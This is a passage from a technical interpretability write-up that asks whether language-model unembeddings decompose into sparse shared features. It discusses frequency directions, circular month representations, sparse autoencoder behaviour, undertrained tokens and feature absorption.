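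This direction has some of the best evidence that models use it, among the shared directions in W_U. Liu and colleagues measured the projection of hidden states onto it in 200 Wikipedia passages. The projection was large at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed large when they shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article halfway through. In Llama-3.1-70B, it became negative, which favours rare tokens over common ones. Reducing this component in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its scores on a set of school mathematics problems, while comparable changes along random directions lowered them.

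The frequency direction is shared, meaningful and used by the model, but its coefficients aren't sparse. In Pythia models, the error fell tenfold within a few hundred training steps. He et al. suggested that the short-lived early features in their Pythia dictionaries reflect a stage when the model predicts mostly from frequency. The timing fits that explanation, but the frequency direction persists in the finished matrix, so it can't simply be one of the features that shrink.

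### Twelve months on a circle

December is as close to January as January is to February. A natural way to represent this is to place the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. If u and v are two perpendicular directions of length 1, the part of a month's unembedding that gives its place in the year is

cos(θ_t) u + sin(θ_t) v

where θ_t is 0 degrees for January, 30 for February and so on.

| Month | Coefficient of u | Coefficient of v |
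|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 |
| February | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| March | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| April | 0 | 1 |
| July | −1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 |

Two shared directions describe all twelve months exactly, but only if their coefficients can vary in sign and size. If each direction could only be on or off, the two would give four combinations, too few for twelve months.

The encoder that He and colleagues use allows graded coefficients but not negative ones. It can still represent the circle exactly with four directions, u, v, −u and −v, using at most two terms per month. If it can use only one term for a month's place in the year, each direction has to cover an arc of the circle, and the fit depends on the number of arcs.

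| Non-negative dictionary | Terms per month | Squared length explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 directions: u, v, −u, −v | 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 directions, four months each | 1 | 72% |
| 4 directions, three months each | 1 | 83% |
| 6 directions, two months each | 1 | 93% |
| 12 directions, one month each | 1 | 100% |

The sparse coding loss is lower when each month has its own direction than when the months share four. Both dictionaries fit the circle perfectly, and the loss has no penalty for extra directions, so the only difference is the L1 penalty. That penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which averages 1.24 per month with the four directions and exactly 1 with twelve. With twelve, the circle appears only in the angles between directions, so no single direction's label would show that December comes just before January.

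Factorisation can still describe the months if we allow signed coefficients or treat u and v as one two-dimensional feature. The months still share these directions, but neither direction has a meaning of its own, because we could rotate both by any angle within their plane and describe the months equally well.

A circle alone also can't produce every prediction a model needs. If h points towards March and the logits range from −10 to 10, March gets 65% of the probability among the months, and February and April get 17% each. This suits a text that suggests early spring. But the two most likely tokens on a circle are always neighbours, and a good model sometimes has to favour both March and September. The months' unembeddings must therefore also differ in other dimensions.

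The best evidence for circles comes from hidden states. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that the top principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at layer 19 arrange the days of the week in a cycle, as Engels and others had reported earlier. When they moved the hidden state gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly. On calendar years, most of their sparse autoencoders had some features that were active on every tenth year and others that indicated the decade.

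Theory also gives a reason to expect circles in token vectors. In the simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues, the eigenvectors of a table of word statistics with the largest eigenvalues determine the vectors. If the statistics for two months depend only on how far apart they are in the year, the eigenvectors for the months are waves around the year. Most of these waves come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues, and each pair places the months on a circle or at the corners of a regular shape inscribed in one.

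The number directions that He and colleagues found in Ministral's calendar words describe a month's position from one to twelve, which places December far from January, whereas a circle would place them side by side. Their SAE found no circle, but it couldn't use negative coefficients, so W_U may still contain one. A direct check would be to compute the principal components of the twelve months' unembeddings and compare the months' order in them with that of twelve random rows.

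### Curves, surfaces and neighbourhoods

The circle is a simple example of a *manifold*, a smooth curve or surface inside a space with more dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of directions spans the whole shape, as the four directions do for the months. In *shattering*, each direction covers its own piece of the shape, as when each month has its own direction. *Dilution* is a mixture in which many overlapping directions are active at once and no small group is enough to represent the shape.

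SAEs trained on artificial vectors that combined circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes captured the shapes best when about four directions were active per vector. With fewer, the SAEs broke the shapes up, and with many more, they diluted each shape across many features. Five types of SAE with 64 to 256 active features were also tested on Llama 3.1 8B, and only SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance were kept. These needed many more features to reconstruct a shape well than the shape has dimensions, so they also diluted the shapes.

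Bhalla and colleagues propose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features partly because there are many equally good ways to divide up a curved shape. If this also explains the unstable directions in the W_U of Qwen3.5-2B, the subspaces those directions span should reappear across seeds.

Their method for finding shapes would be hard to use on W_U because it relies on measuring which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other over many texts. A model has only one unembedding for each token, so there are only twelve examples for the months, plus a few spelling variants. We learn little by calling them a manifold, because a smooth curve can pass through any twelve points. A claim about the months has to be more specific, for example that their unembeddings lie close to a plane, when twelve unrelated vectors would span eleven dimensions around their average.

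In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took the 1,200 nearest neighbors of each token vector in GPT-2 medium (which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding) and counted how many principal components explained 95% of their variance. The examples they report range from 508 components for "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit". They interpret these counts as a sign that the vectors lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the embedding space.

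Their own controls make this hard to accept. Gaussian noise scored 611 on the same measure, although its points lie on no such manifold, and random vectors with real tokens as neighbours scored about 605. Even the lowest-scoring example is only 17% below the Gaussian noise. The differences between tokens are more informative. The neighbours of "56" are other numbers, and the neighbours of "police" include "cops" and "NYPD", while tokens that score above the noise have neighbours with little in common.

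Lee and colleagues also found that much of this geometry is similar across models of the same family. They compared the angles between the vectors of 20,000 tokens. In Llama 3, the unembeddings of most models had similar patterns of angles, but the input embeddings of models with separate input and unembedding matrices didn't. The Gemma 2 models matched each other less well.

They then approximated each Llama 3 unembedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to one. For most tokens, the weights were similar from model to model. Sparse and dense sums explain this equally well. If the models gave their tokens the same sparse coefficients and differed only in their feature directions, averaging two tokens' coefficients would give the average of their unembeddings in every model. Averages also carry over whenever one model's unembeddings are a linear function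 of another's, which does not require sparse coefficients. The agreement does suggest that the instability of SAE directions comes more from the method than from accidents in W_U.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single dictionary with local descriptions. It divides the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions, each with its own centre and ten directions. Some regions correspond to one word, such as "National", and their directions separate its uses. Others cover a topic, such as films. Moving hidden states towards a region's centre steered the models' output better than SAE features did in most of the paper's tests.

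This is still a sum of directions. A thousand regions would give 11,000 directions, and a vector that belongs to a single region would use 11 of them. It differs in which directions can occur together. If animal words and tool words are in different regions, each region needs its own plural direction, whereas the claim about unembeddings requires "cats" and "hammers" to share one.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

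A vocabulary can contain tokens that never occur in the training data, because developers often choose the vocabulary from a different collection of text. An example of these *undertrained tokens* is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. Lee and colleagues suspect that undertrained tokens explain a group of Llama 3 unembeddings whose neighbour weights had nothing in common between models. They think these unembeddings are still close to their random starting values.

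The idea that unused tokens keep their random starting vectors is most plausible for input embeddings, since training with softmax also adjusts the unembeddings of tokens that never occur. By the argument of Gao and colleagues, the unembeddings of unused tokens should consist of a random starting vector plus a push in a common direction. A dictionary can describe the push with one shared feature, meaning roughly "never predict this token", but it can't describe the random part sparsely because that part has no shared features.

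We could limit the claim to tokens that the model has had a chance to learn. For example, Liu and colleagues used only the 70% of tokens that occurred most often in their text sample. But this makes V smaller, and the dictionary must be small compared with the number of remaining tokens. With the same cut-off, the smaller dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B would have 19% as many directions as tokens instead of 13%, and the main dictionary would have 76% instead of 53%.

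### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

All dogs are animals, so every token with a canine feature should also have the animal feature. A sparsity penalty can hide this relationship. Suppose the animal direction is (1, 0), the canine direction is (0, 1), and the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Describing "dog" with these directions takes two terms, whose coefficients add up to 2.

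If we replace the canine direction with (0.71, 0.71), "dog" takes only one term, with a coefficient of 1.41. The fit is still exact and the dictionary is no larger, but the L1 penalty is lower. The new direction includes the animal part of "dog", an effect researchers call *feature absorption*. The animal feature is now active for "cat" and other animals but not for "dog", so a reader going by its label would predict the wrong coefficient for a common animal. Training an SAE with a fixed k similarly favors absorption, because it frees a term for something else.

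Absorption leaves the logits unchanged but can attribute them to the wrong feature. In a context that calls for an animal of any kind, h might be (1, 0), which gives both tokens a logit of 1. With the original directions, the whole logit of "dog" comes from the animal direction, but after absorption it all comes from the canine direction, even though the context doesn't favor dogs over other animals.

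This might explain some gaps in the features of Ministral's unembeddings, such as the missing position directions for "Monday" and "December". If a more specific direction has absorbed the position, that direction should have a large dot product with the position direction. If it doesn't, either the SAE missed the position or the unembedding doesn't contain it.

A defender can check for a general property with a dot product instead of a coefficient. In the example, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for both "cat" and "dog", whichever dictionary we use. The probes that He and colleagues trained on Pythia's unembeddings work this way, so absorption in a dictionary wouldn't affect them. But the feature set F_t then no longer lists all the token's properties, and factorisation is attractive largely because it provides such a list.

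### Telling the descriptions apart

A dense low-rank sum, clusters, local subspaces and a sparse sum can all fit W_U fairly well given enough parameters, but they make different predictions about tokens left out of the fit.

| Description | Prediction | Evidence from unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Dense low-rank sum | A small share of the principal components explains nearly all the variance | Frequency is a dense direction, but Pythia-1B needs at least 1,360 of 2,048 components to match its sparse dictionary |
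| Clusters | Tokens differ from their cluster's centre in unrelated ways, so a plural offset doesn't fit new nouns | Offsets in Llama 2 do fit held-out pairs, though only approximately |
| Local subspaces | A plural offset learned from animals fits other animals but not tools | Shafran and colleagues tested regions on hidden states only |
| Sparse sum of shared directions | The same plural offset fits animals and tools, and other seeds find the same directions | Offsets from mixed lists of nouns fit held-out pairs, but most SAE directions change with the seed |

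We could test whether nouns share one plural direction by computing the plural offset from animal nouns only, then measuring how much of the singular–plural difference it explains for held-out animals, for tools and for abstract nouns. Equal fits would favour one shared direction, and a good fit for animals alone would favour local subspaces. If the offset explained, say, 30% of the squared difference for animals and 10% for tools, the unembeddings would have both a general plural direction and one local to animals, and the dictionary would need an entry for each.
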